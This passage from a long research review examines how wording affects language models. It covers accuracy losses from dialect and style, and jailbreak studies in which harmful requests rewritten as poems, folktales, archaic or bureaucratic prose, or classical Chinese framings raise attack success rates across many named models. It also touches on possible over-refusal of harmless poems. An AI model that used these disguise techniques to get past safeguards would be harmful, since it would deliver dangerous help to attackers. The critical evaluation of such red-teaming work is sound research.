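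Pan and colleagues report reductions in accuracy of up to 20%, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the score could fall but not rise. In Singaporean English, Gemma got 21.6% of such questions wrong on MMLU. Yet its accuracy on all the questions that the software had changed was 34.1%, the same as in standard English, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. With four options per question, 34% is not far above chance, and much of the change probably came from the model guessing differently.

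The losses are smaller when accuracy is measured over all the changed questions. Depending on the dialect, GPT-4o-mini lost 0.5 to 3.1 points on BoolQ, 0.1 to 1.6 on SciQ, and 1.7 to 6.1 on MMLU. The largest loss, 6.1 points for Chicano English on MMLU, is also the least certain. The software changed only 6,772 of the MMLU questions for that dialect, and Pan and colleagues compared the result with the standard score on 11,672, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

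Singaporean English raised perplexity the most and usually lowered accuracy the most. The software changed nearly every question for Singaporean English but well under half of the BoolQ questions for Chicano English, so the number of changes could explain both effects. Grammar seems to matter more than the general strangeness of a dialect. Pan and colleagues singled out three rules: using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "it's a problem with the car"; leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun; and replacing "you" with "y'all". On the questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy loss from the full dialect. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy.

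Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *EnDive*, found large losses on some benchmarks. They had GPT-4o translate problems from 12 benchmarks into five dialects, using three verified examples for each dialect, and discarded translations that stayed too close to the original. Native speakers gave a sample of 120 translations high marks for keeping the meaning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.9% on GSM8K in African American English, against 89.5% in standard English. When the model worked step by step, the gap was much smaller, at 84.1% against 90.3%.

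Dialect alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 29 points. On SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems, the same model lost only 1.4 points in the same dialect. *EnDive* also reports some higher scores in dialect than in standard English. On one set of coding problems with step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.3% in standard English and between 83% and 87% in every dialect. Dialect seems unlikely to make a model better at Python, so the comparison probably includes some other difference, such as the format of the answers or which problems were left after filtering. The study is reasonable evidence that dialect often lowers accuracy, but weak evidence of how much.

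### Personas and informal questions

People also differ in style within a single dialect. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions as 1,200 imaginary people might phrase them. The researchers created these people by pairing 100 short character sketches with 12 attributes, such as being a teenager, a native speaker of Spanish or a college graduate. A model then checked that each rewrite kept the information needed to answer correctly. They tested ten open models, the largest with 109 billion parameters, on reading, common sense and data science coding tasks.

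Truong and colleagues compared the quarter of personas with the best results to the quarter with the worst. They report gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on the three tasks, but these look like relative changes. For Qwen-3-32B, one of the larger models, accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on common sense and from 18% to 12% on code, a drop of only 6 points but a third in relative terms. Choosing these groups after seeing the results also widens the gap.

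Plain, hesitant writing reduced accuracy here. Fourteen personas ranked in the bottom quarter on all three tasks for at least six of the ten models, and nine of them had the description "less than high school-educated". Their questions used simpler sentences and more words of uncertainty, while the highest-ranked personas wrote dense, academic prose. However, a language model generated the writing for these personas, and real people with little schooling may write quite differently.

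A style can also cause errors in the software around a model. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model. They made questions less formal, more polite, harder to read or less grammatical, and tested nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the rewording reduced the number of correct answers by 10.8% when the model worked alone and by 22.5% when it used the search results.

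The search step failed to find the right documents. In the worst case, informal wording cut the share of searches that found the answer by 40%. Politeness did much less harm. The researchers checked 250 rewritten questions by hand and found that about 5% no longer had the original answer, so part of the measured loss comes from the rewriting. But a company that tests only its language model will miss any effect of dialect or informal tone on its search engine.

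### Classical Chinese as a language for reasoning

*Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (Li and Zhou, October 2026) found a benefit from an archaic register, but it changed the language in which a model reasons, not the wording of the questions. Li and Zhou had a large model rewrite 10,000 examples of written reasoning from modern Chinese into classical Chinese, the much terser literary language of imperial China. The average length fell from 1,458 characters to 421. They then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to reason in this style before giving a short answer.

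On 588 exam questions, the result depended on how much text each model could write.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reasoning at length in modern Chinese | 11.4% | 58.8% |
| Trained on compact modern Chinese | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Trained on classical Chinese | 52.9% | 55.6% |

Under the tight limit, the original model ran out of room and left 87.5% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7.5% for the classical version. Most of the improvement came from brevity, since a version trained on concise modern Chinese did almost as well. The classical version led it by 0.7 points, or about four questions, under the tight limit and by 2.2 points under the loose one. When length was not a constraint, the original model was the most accurate of the three.

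The experiment shows that a small model can reason in an archaic register with little loss of accuracy once it has had examples, but not how well an untrained model understands a request in classical Chinese.

### Which styles cost accuracy

| Style | Loss of accuracy | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3 to 6 points on average for open models, 1 to 2 for frontier models | Eighteen, up to GPT-5.4 |
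| Archaic or bureaucratic English | None found | Two small open models |
| African American English, written by speakers | 7 points on average, 3 for o1 | Thirteen models from 2024 or earlier |
| Six dialects, produced by grammar rules | Usually 0 to 6 points | Three models, up to GPT-4o-mini |
| Persona rewriting | About 5 points between the best and worst groups | Qwen-3-32B, one of ten open models |
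| Informal, polite, hard to read or ungrammatical | About a tenth of correct answers, or a fifth with document search | Nine open models |

When a change of style leaves the text readable, small and older models typically lose a few points of accuracy, and the strongest models in these tests lose one to three. The strangeness of a style is a poor predictor of the loss. Angry or disgusted modern English lowers accuracy more than Shakespearean English does, at least in the small models tested on both.

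GSM8K and MultiArith may also be too easy to reveal a loss in the best models, since GPT-5.4 already solves 97% of GSM8K and 99% of MultiArith. In *TEMPER*, four open models lost 2.5 points on GSM8K problems of fewer than 30 words but 7.7 points on those of 80 to 120 words. Current models might lose more on long, difficult tasks than on school arithmetic.

None of these studies tested problems written in verse. The result for archaic language is a poor guide to verse, because an archaic version usually keeps the original's explicit nouns and numbers, while a poem may replace them with images. A fair test would rewrite ordinary problems in verse, check that people can still solve them, and compare a model's scores on the verse and on prose paraphrases of the same length.

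### Measuring accuracy and refusal together

The studies described so far measured ability on harmless tasks without testing refusal. Souly and colleagues connected the two by asking GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, using each of 37 techniques for getting past refusal. The techniques that most reduced refusal tended to produce the worst results, as they had with harmful requests.

This trend may not hold for mild changes of style. The 37 techniques included persuasion and role play as well as unusual encodings, which can make a question hard to read. A correlation across such a mixture is weak evidence about verse or dialect in particular. Some of the most effective techniques also preserved much of the model's ability, and rewriting by another language model scored well even when the measure included answer quality.

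Testers who only count refusals can badly overrate how well unusual wording works. Five people rated 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1 for how far they met a harmful request. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for the scoring system that Souly and colleagues built. When they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for translating requests into a language with little training data, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

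Harmful answers are hard to grade because the grader needs to know the subject. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making models refuse questions in school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice biology, whose answers anyone can check. In some tests the researchers gave a Llama model a standing instruction to decline the subject, and in others they trained it to refuse. For a third set they replaced harmless objects in maths problems with sinister ones, such as fruit with bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these problems without further training.

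The researchers then applied eight ways of overcoming refusal and recorded two results for each, the share of questions that the model answered and the share of those answers that were correct. They call the relative loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on answered questions) ÷ original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B, for example, originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. With a technique that has a 91% tax, only about 8% of its answers are correct. A tester who counted only refusals would call this technique a success, although it makes the model nearly useless for the task. The formula excludes refused questions, so a technique that rarely gets the model to answer can still have a low tax.

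The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight methods of bypassing refusal. Giving the model a contrary instruction, training it further, or filling the prompt with many examples of compliance barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the model kept its ability after learning to refuse. Automated rewriting by another language model reduced accuracy on maths by up to 92%, even in versions where the researchers had told the rewriting model not to change the question. Translation, the method most similar to a change of style, reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest competition problems.

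Techniques that got past refusal equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. The drop was not consistently larger on harder problems, and two of the rewriting methods reduced accuracy most on school maths.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals came from its ordinary safety training, the largest loss was 26%. To rule out odd subject matter as the cause, Nikolić and colleagues wrote parallel, harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the sinister problems whose harmless versions the model had solved. As with the dialect questions that a model had first answered correctly in standard English, this selection makes chance losses more likely than chance gains, so chance may have slightly increased the 26% figure.

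Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in the largest as in the smallest. Those models date from 2024, and it is unclear whether the much stronger models of late 2026 still lose as much. The same design would work for verse, archaic English and dialect. A researcher could train a current model to refuse harmless maths problems, then pose them in each style to measure refusal and accuracy on the same questions without producing harmful text.

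## Refusal when requests are written as poems or folktales

Much of the evidence on verse and refusal comes from Icaro Lab, a collaboration between the company DexAI and researchers at Sapienza University of Rome. In the lab's main experiment, from November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Members of the lab wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and a language model turned the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts into English verse. Each model received each poem once, as a single message, under its maker's default safety settings.

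### The handwritten poems

Each handwritten poem was a request for help with cyberattacks, manipulating people, freeing an AI system from human control, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 25 models gave 310 unsafe answers out of 500, an attack success rate (ASR) of 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems unsafely. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave two unsafe answers, GPT-5 Mini gave one, and GPT-5 Nano gave none.

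With only 20 poems, each model's rate is a rough estimate. Two unsafe answers in 20 is an attack success rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%. GPT-5 Nano gave no unsafe answers, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The poems are enough to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was far less safe than GPT-5 on requests like these, but not to rank the three GPT-5 models.

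Some poems drew unsafe answers from many more models than others. Two about cyberattacks did so from 21 of the 25 models, while one about psychological abuse did so from only 6. The average ASR by subject was 78% for cyberattacks, 68% for loss of control, 53% for CBRN weapons and 44% for manipulation. Each subject had only three to seven poems, so one or two unusually effective or ineffective poems could account for much of the difference between subjects.

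A more serious problem is that Bisconti and colleagues report no prose results for these 20 requests, so readers can't tell how much of the 62% is due to verse. Some of the models might have answered the same requests in plain prose. The AILuminate prose results can't be used for comparison because those prompts ask for different things. Bisconti and colleagues also call the poems the "Top 20" handwritten prompts in the heading of one results table. If they wrote more poems and kept those that worked best, the 62% is too high as an estimate for handwritten poems in general.

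Federico Pierucci, a member of the team, told DW (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025) that the handwritten poems were the most effective and that humans are apparently still better at writing poetry. The figures only weakly support this, because the handwritten and machine-written poems made different requests. The gap between the two sets was widest for models that usually refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 45% of the handwritten poems and 9.69% of the machine-written ones. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the rates were 50% and 8.94%. Better poetry could explain the gap, but so could the choice of subjects or the selection of poems.

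Press reports oversimplified the result. Wired's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) said that a poem could get ChatGPT to help build a nuclear bomb. The two poems on nuclear subjects drew unsafe answers from 14 and 10 of the 25 models, but GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to only two poems in the whole set. Bisconti and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models through developer interfaces, not through ChatGPT. An answer counted as "unsafe" if it offered help, whether or not that help would have worked.

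### The 1,200 converted prompts

The larger set is better evidence because each of the 25 models also received the 1,200 original prompts in prose, for about 60,000 answers in all. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems, using five of the handwritten ones as examples of style. The average ASR across the models rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse.

| Company | ASR in prose (%) | ASR in verse (%) | Rise (points) | Ratio |
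|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90 | 72.04 | 62.15 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.86 | 65.76 | 56.91 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 6.32 | 62.20 | 55.87 | 9.8 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89 | 70.65 | 48.76 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05 | 52.20 | 46.15 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.32 | 46.51 | 38.19 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.88 | 34.99 | 23.11 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 8.71 | 6.95 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 5.24 | 3.12 | 2.5 |
| All models | 8.08 | 43.07 | 34.99 | 5.3 |

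The best-known figure from the study, that verse made attacks "up to 18 times" more successful, comes from a single model. Qwen3-Max's attack success rate rose from 2.93% in prose to 55.44% in verse, a ratio of about 19. Nine other models had a larger rise than its 52.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.1 had the largest, 67.9 points, but its ratio was only 8.7 because it started at 8.81%. Companies with similar ratios also had very different rates of unsafe answers. OpenAI's ratio was 4.9 and Meta's was 5.6, but Meta's models gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the poems and OpenAI's to fewer than one in ten.

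The overall average of 43% describes few of the models well. Twelve had an ASR above 55% in verse, seven, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, were below 10%, and only six fell in between. These results support Bisconti and colleagues' conclusion that the company behind a model predicted its vulnerability better than its size or ability did. The results do not support their further statement that every model became less safe in verse. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 unsafe answers to about 7. GPT-5 Nano's rise, from about 10 unsafe answers to about 18, is small enough to be due to chance.

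Unsafe answers became more common in all twelve AILuminate hazard categories. The rise was largest for privacy, from 8.07% to 52.78%, and smallest for sexual content, from 11.90% to 36.54%. Weak safety training on one subject therefore cannot explain the effect, although some subjects were better protected than others.

Bisconti and colleagues also compare verse with the specialized jailbreak techniques that MLCommons had applied to its own prompts. Those techniques raised the ASR by about 20 points, from 20.11% to 39.93%, compared with 35 points for verse. The comparison is rough because MLCommons labelled the answers with its own evaluator, whose thresholds Bisconti and colleagues could not fully reproduce.

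### What changed besides the form

When DeepSeek-R1 turned the prompts into poems, it also replaced many explicit words with metaphor, made the prompts longer and gave them a literary setting. Separating the effects of these changes from those of metre and rhyme would require at least two more versions of each request, one in prose as long and indirect as the poem and one in verse that keeps the explicit words. Bisconti and colleagues tested neither, so their design cannot show that "stylistic variation alone" can get past current safeguards, as they conclude.

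A developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether the metre or the absence of certain words causes the unsafe answers. If the missing words are responsible, training a model on sonnets would help only to the extent that sonnets happen to avoid those words. An attacker doesn't need to know the cause, because a single automatic rewrite was enough to make unsafe answers five times as common.

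*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, May 2026), by members of the same lab, tested Qwen3-14B, an open model that was not among the original 25, on AILuminate prompts and on verse versions of them, again written by DeepSeek-R1. The model gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prose prompts (10.44%) and 563 of 1,200 poems (46.92%). This is close to the 2025 average, so the result holds for another model, though the method was nearly the same and the model was hardly new. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and when the team removed poetic devices one at a time, the loss of alarming words mattered more than rhyme.

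The rewriting instruction in that paper went beyond changing the form of the request. According to the 2025 description, however, DeepSeek-R1 had to preserve the request faithfully, without making it more harmful or more effective. If the lab used the same instruction both times, the 43% measures the effect of deliberate disguise as well as verse.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also labelled by hand the answers to 20 pairs of poems and prose versions. The pairs cover the same four subjects as the handwritten poems of 2025, and may or may not include those poems. Seven of the poems and six of the prose versions drew unsafe answers. Twenty pairs are too few to show whether verse raises or lowers the rate of unsafe answers. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of verse runs from a fall of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 34. Still, the large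 gap found in the converted prompts does not appear in this small comparison, which is why a prose baseline for the original 20 poems would have been valuable.

João Queiroz, a Brazilian scholar of the arts and linguistics, makes several of the same criticisms from the perspective of literary theory in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025). He objects that Bisconti and colleagues treated poetry as a single category, without controlling metre, rhyme, line breaks or vocabulary complexity. He also finds it circular to have language models both write the poems and judge the answers, and notes that outsiders cannot check poems that the lab keeps secret for safety reasons.

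Queiroz ran no experiment. He mainly proposes tests in Portuguese, which has strong traditions of sung and improvised verse and in which models may have seen fewer safety examples than in English. These tests would have to vary the metre systematically, which is hard because readers can count the syllables of a line differently depending on how they run its vowels together. He also suggests that experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce might lower refusal even more than verse, because models would be less likely to recognize it as literature. This is a guess, but testing it would help show whether recognizable poetic form matters.

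### How far to trust the labels

Three open models judged the answers: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. To check the judges, five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 of the answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the people and the judges. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the poems. DeepSeek's models did at least as badly on poems that people wrote, with ASRs of 85% to 95%, which suggests that their poor results weren't due to finding a related model's poems easy to read.

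Judge error cannot plausibly explain the main result. If half of the "unsafe" labels on answers to poems were wrong and all the labels on answers to prose were right, the ASR in verse would still be about 21.5%, well over twice the rate in prose. The results for the safest models are more vulnerable to judge error. GPT-5's ASR rose from 1.10% to 6.14%, or about 60 extra unsafe answers in 1,200. Judges could produce nearly all of that rise by mislabelling one in twenty safe replies to poems but none to prose.

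Bisconti and colleagues reply to such doubts that their labelling was deliberately conservative, so the true rates are probably higher. They cite their prose ASR of 8.08%, much lower than the 20.11% MLCommons reports. But most replies to a blunt harmful request are plain refusals, which are easy to label, so a low rate in prose is limited evidence of how the judges treat a reply that interprets a poem or answers with another poem. Under the labelling rules, compliant engagement with a harmful request also counted as unsafe, even if the answer contained no usable detail, and the paper cites research showing that judge models tend to label too many answers unsafe. The claim that 43% is a lower bound is therefore weak.

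The text and tables of the paper disagree in several places:

- Bisconti and colleagues write that people labelled 5% of the answers, but 600 of about 60,000 is 1%.
- They describe the increase from prose to verse as up to threefold in one passage and up to eighteenfold in another.
- They count eight CBRN poems and three on loss of control when they describe the handwritten set, but list seven and four in the results.
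- They say that 13 models exceeded an ASR of 70% on the handwritten poems and that five stayed below 35%. By their own table, the numbers are 12 and four.

These slips don't affect the headline figures, since the results for the individual models average to 62%, 8.08% and 43.07%, allowing for rounding. They do suggest that the team prepared the paper in a hurry, and that readers should rely on the tables where the text differs from them.

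Because each prompt was sent only once, a second run might noticeably change a model's score on the set of 20 prompts. On the set of 1,200, the random variation in a model's answers mostly averages out, leaving an uncertainty of at most about 3 points either way. For both sets, a single attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The default settings could also bias the results in either direction. Bisconti and colleagues note that the filters and other software in a finished product might block some of these answers, but might also make the problem worse.

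### Whether smaller models refuse more

Bisconti and colleagues reported that smaller models "consistently" refused more poems than larger ones from the same company. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern well, and with 1,200 prompts the differences are too large to be chance, but the other families mostly do not fit.

| Models, smaller first | ASR in verse, converted prompts (%) | Change with size |
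|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 | Rises |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 | Almost flat |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Large | 65.5, 69.4 | Rises slightly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 | Rises, then falls |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 35.6, 34.4 | Almost flat |
| Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6, 43.4 | Falls |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Max | 69.1, 55.4 | Falls |
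| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 23.3, 8.9 | Falls |

Several companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so parts of this ordering are based on how they market them. Even so, the clearest examples of both trends come from OpenAI. When requests were written in verse, larger models were less safe than smaller ones in the GPT-5 family but safer in the gpt-oss family.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models either fail to work out the metaphors or refuse whatever looks odd, but the pattern they are explaining holds mainly for GPT-5 and partly for Claude. Even there, poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. Qwen3-14B, a small model by the standards of 2025, understood the poems well enough to give unsafe answers to 47% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is generally more capable, should have been able to read them too. A habit of refusing odd inputs is harder to rule out. Without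 a count of how often the models refuse harmless poems, Haiku's 0.60% rate of unsafe answers could reflect either good judgement or over-refusal.

### The folktale study

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues from the same lab tested stories instead of verse. They wrote 40 short stories by hand, each containing harmful material, and asked the models to analyze their structure as folklorists do with traditional tales. They tested the same 25 models and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, used the same three judges, and found an attack success rate of 71.3%. The rates ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout.

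The models that had resisted the handwritten poems resisted the tales much less. GPT-5 Nano's attack success rate (ASR) rose from zero to 38%, and GPT-5's rose from 10% to 43%. Anthropic's models averaged 47.5% on the tales and OpenAI's averaged 50%. Some of the models that had resisted the poems least resisted the tales slightly more, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR falling from 100% to 86%. Size made little difference, with an ASR of 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium ones and 66.4% for small ones.

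Requests about manipulation succeeded least often in the handwritten poems but most often in the tales, at 95%. Cyberattacks followed at 89.7%, while requests about CBRN weapons and loss of control succeeded 51.5% and 46.2% of the time. The team suspects that companies train their models more intensively against weapons requests, and that manipulation blends easily into a story. The first reason is plausible but doesn't explain why manipulation did worst in verse. Because each set has so few items, the particular requests may affect the results as much as the subject does.

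The overall figure probably covers all 40 tales, because the rates for individual models, which the team labels as covering all 40, average 71%. Several captions instead describe the figures as covering the ten most successful prompts, which would make them far too high as estimates for the whole set. A rate of 94% is also impossible with 40 answers, since 37 would be 92.5% and 38 would be 95%. Some answers must be missing from the count, or the team must have run some tales more than once.

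Bisconti and colleagues explain these attacks using two kinds of failure that Wei and colleagues described. They argue that the poems mainly exploit mismatched generalization, because verse is common in pretraining data and rare in safety data. They think the tales do this too, but also create competing objectives, because the model has an apparently legitimate scholarly task and doing it thoroughly means spelling out the harmful material. They add that both failures probably play some part in both kinds of attack.

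The higher success rate against GPT-5 and Claude fits this account, but the study has no condition that could confirm it. The team predicted that the tales would work better than direct requests and ordinary fictional prose, but reports results for neither. Isolating the effect of the scholarly task would require testing the same story followed by a plain question, and the same task applied to material in ordinary prose. A simpler possible explanation for the high rates is that the stories already contained some harmful material, so a model could be labelled "unsafe" partly for restating it, whereas a model that answers a poem has to supply the content itself. The tales may therefore give an attacker less new help than the poems do, even though their ASR is higher.

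One of the team's observations is evidence against competing objectives as the explanation. Even models that refused rarely pointed to the harmful material in the story, which the team takes as a sign that they were being generally cautious and had not recognized the attack. If the models that complied also failed to recognize it, perhaps because the scholarly frame made the harm look innocent, they had no conflicting aims to resolve.

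### Other literary styles and the models of 2026

The lab next tested newer models and more styles. In April 2026, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, had a DeepSeek model rewrite AILuminate prompts in five prose styles: a folktale-like story, dense bureaucratic language, a fragmentary philosophical text, archaic theological language and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.84% for the original prompts and about 55% for the rewritten ones, ranging from 36.83% for the memoir style to 64.68% for the theological one.

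Among 2026 models, ASR varied as widely between companies as it had for verse. On the rewritten prompts, it was 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4, 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.2% for Grok 4.20 and 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither Claude model gave an unsafe answer to a CBRN request, although the ASR for these requests was 57.5% across all models. The reported percentages imply about 45 CBRN prompts per model, so the true rates for the Claude models could still be several percent.

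Five models took part in all three of the lab's large tests, which gives a rough comparison of the styles.

| Model | Converted prompts in verse (%) | Folktales (%) | Five humanities styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 33 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9 | 57 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3 | 77 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4 | 88 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 94 | 61.5 |

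All five models were least vulnerable to verse. They ranked in almost the same order on each test, but a low attack success rate in verse did not carry over to the other styles. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was 8.9% in verse and more than 55% in both of the other tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been safer in verse than in prose, gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the humanities prompts.

Like the folktales, all five humanities styles came with a scholarly task that gave the model a second aim. Galisai and colleagues designed them to exploit both mismatched generalization and competing objectives, but did not test the styles and tasks separately. The 55% is therefore the result of style and task combined, and the comparison does not show that theology or bureaucratic prose is inherently more dangerous than poetry.

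Their judges also had instructions to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. This rule did not make every answer look harmful, since it also applied to the original prompts, where the ASR was under 4%. But a judge is more likely to be uncertain about an essay on an obscure text than about a plain refusal, so the rule could raise the measured rate more for the rewritten prompts than for the originals. The labelling that this lab calls cautious can therefore increase the ASR.

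The benchmark left out verse, so it cannot show whether 2026 models handle poems better than 2025 models did. However, outsiders can check it more easily than the handwritten poems. The lab has published the code, and Inspect Evals' *AHB*, an entry in an open catalogue of AI tests, lists the commands for running the benchmark on other models.

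## Archaic languages, dialects and languages with little training data

The risks of using a language variety that is rare in safety training depend on whether it is also rare in pretraining. Classical Chinese is probably rare only in safety training. Two thousand years of histories, poems and philosophy survive in it, so pretraining data includes a good deal of it, but developers have little reason to write safety examples in it. A large model can probably understand a harmful request in classical Chinese, so the main question is whether it will refuse.

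Many dialects and small languages are rare in both kinds of data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. Models can still read most African American English because it shares most of its vocabulary with standard English, but they are somewhat less accurate with it. In a language such as Hmong or Guarani, a model may be unable to follow the request or write a usable answer. A low attack success rate (ASR) may then reflect poor comprehension rather than good safety training.

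### Classical Chinese and the effect of framing

*Obscure but Effective* (2026) reported that an automated search for classical Chinese wordings got past refusal more reliably than earlier attacks. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, wanted to know whether the classical Chinese itself was responsible. When Xu reran the method, it got past refusal on every request.

The experiment, from September 2026, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. It covered classical Chinese and two living regional varieties, Shanghainese and Cantonese. For each variety, Xu compared six conditions. Three used plain versions of the request, one each in the original English, Mandarin and the variety itself. In the other three, software searched for an effective way to frame the request, in either the variety or standard Mandarin. The 36 combinations of variety, condition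 and model produced 1,800 answers.

| Wording | Search over framings | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | No | 0–2% | 2% |
| Mandarin | No | 2–6% | 2% |
| Classical Chinese | No | 2% | 8% |
| Shanghainese | No | 2% | 4% |
| Cantonese | No | 2% | 0% |
| Standard Mandarin | Yes | 100% | 98–100% |
| Classical Chinese, Shanghainese or Cantonese | Yes | 100% | 100% |

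Plain translation made almost no difference. Across both models, the plain versions in the three varieties drew 9 unsafe answers out of 300, compared with 8 for Mandarin and 5 for English. With search, even standard Mandarin reached an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100%. When Xu replaced the framings, many of which drew on Chinese culture, with culturally neutral ones, the ASR was again 100% for both models, including for English requests.

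These results suggest that classical Chinese wording was neither necessary nor sufficient to overcome refusal in these two models. They also help to separate two of the explanations for why rewording works. A plain translation into classical Chinese is unusual in style but still states the request openly. If refusal depended mainly on whether safety training had covered the style, the translation should have reduced refusal sharply. Refusal hardly changed, which fits better with the idea that models respond to recognizable signs of harm, and that framings work by hiding those signs or giving the model another aim.

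Xu's results also make it more likely that the scholarly task accompanying the archaic theological prompts in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* caused much of their high ASR, though Xu did not test archaic English.

Success seems to depend on the framing rather than the repeated search. With the neutral framings, the software needed an average of 1.24 to 1.54 attempts per request, so the first attempt usually worked. Xu also began testing a method that sampled framings without learning from earlier failures. This method succeeded on all 33 requests tried in classical Chinese on GPT-4o, but the tests of the other five combinations of language variety and model were unfinished.

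### Limits of the classical Chinese experiment

Fifty requests are too few to rule out a moderate effect of plain classical Chinese. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave four unsafe answers (8%) to the classical Chinese versions and one to the English versions. The 95% interval for the 8% rate runs from about 3% to 19%, so the true rate could be about the same as the English one or several times as high.

The conditions with search have the opposite problem, because nearly every attack succeeds and a variety that makes attacks somewhat easier can hardly raise the success rate. The number of attempts needed still gives some information. With neutral framings, attacks on GPT-4o took an average of 1.24 attempts to succeed in English and 1.36 in what Xu calls a generic Chinese register, while those on DeepSeek-Reasoner took 1.52 and 1.40. The register therefore made little difference by this measure either,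 although averages so close to one leave little room for a difference.

The near-total success rates also depend heavily on how the answers were scored. GPT-4o, which was also one of the target models, rated how fully each answer carried out the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 5. Xu multiplied this rating by 20, added 20 points if the answer passed a keyword check, and counted a total of 80 or more as a success, so an answer rated 3 succeeded if it passed the check.

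A second judge, Qwen-Max, scored a sample of the answers as a check. With the keyword bonus, its scores lowered the ASR under search from 100% to 88.8%. Without the bonus, GPT-4o counted only about 5% of the 303 sampled answers as successes, while Qwen-Max counted about 45%. About half of the sample came from the conditions with search, so on ratings alone GPT-4o would have passed at most about a tenth of the answers obtained by search, and Qwen-Max at most about nine tenths.

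The contrast between plain and framed requests is better supported than the 100% figure. When Xu lowered the pass mark from 80 points to 40, plain requests still succeeded only 6.3% of the time, so the higher mark had not excluded many partly harmful answers. It is much less certain how often the framed requests produced complete and useful harmful answers. Both target models were well behind the best systems by the time the paper appeared.

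### Why two dialect studies seem to disagree

Haq and Saldías report that refusals fell to near zero when users wrote in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They call this a "dialect jailbreak". *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models gave very few unsafe answers to harmful Arabic prompts, many of them in dialect. The results are not directly comparable, because the first study measured refusals and the second measured unsafe answers.

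| | Haq and Saldías | Zaghouani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Complete a harmless sentence from Wikipedia | Respond to a harmful prompt |
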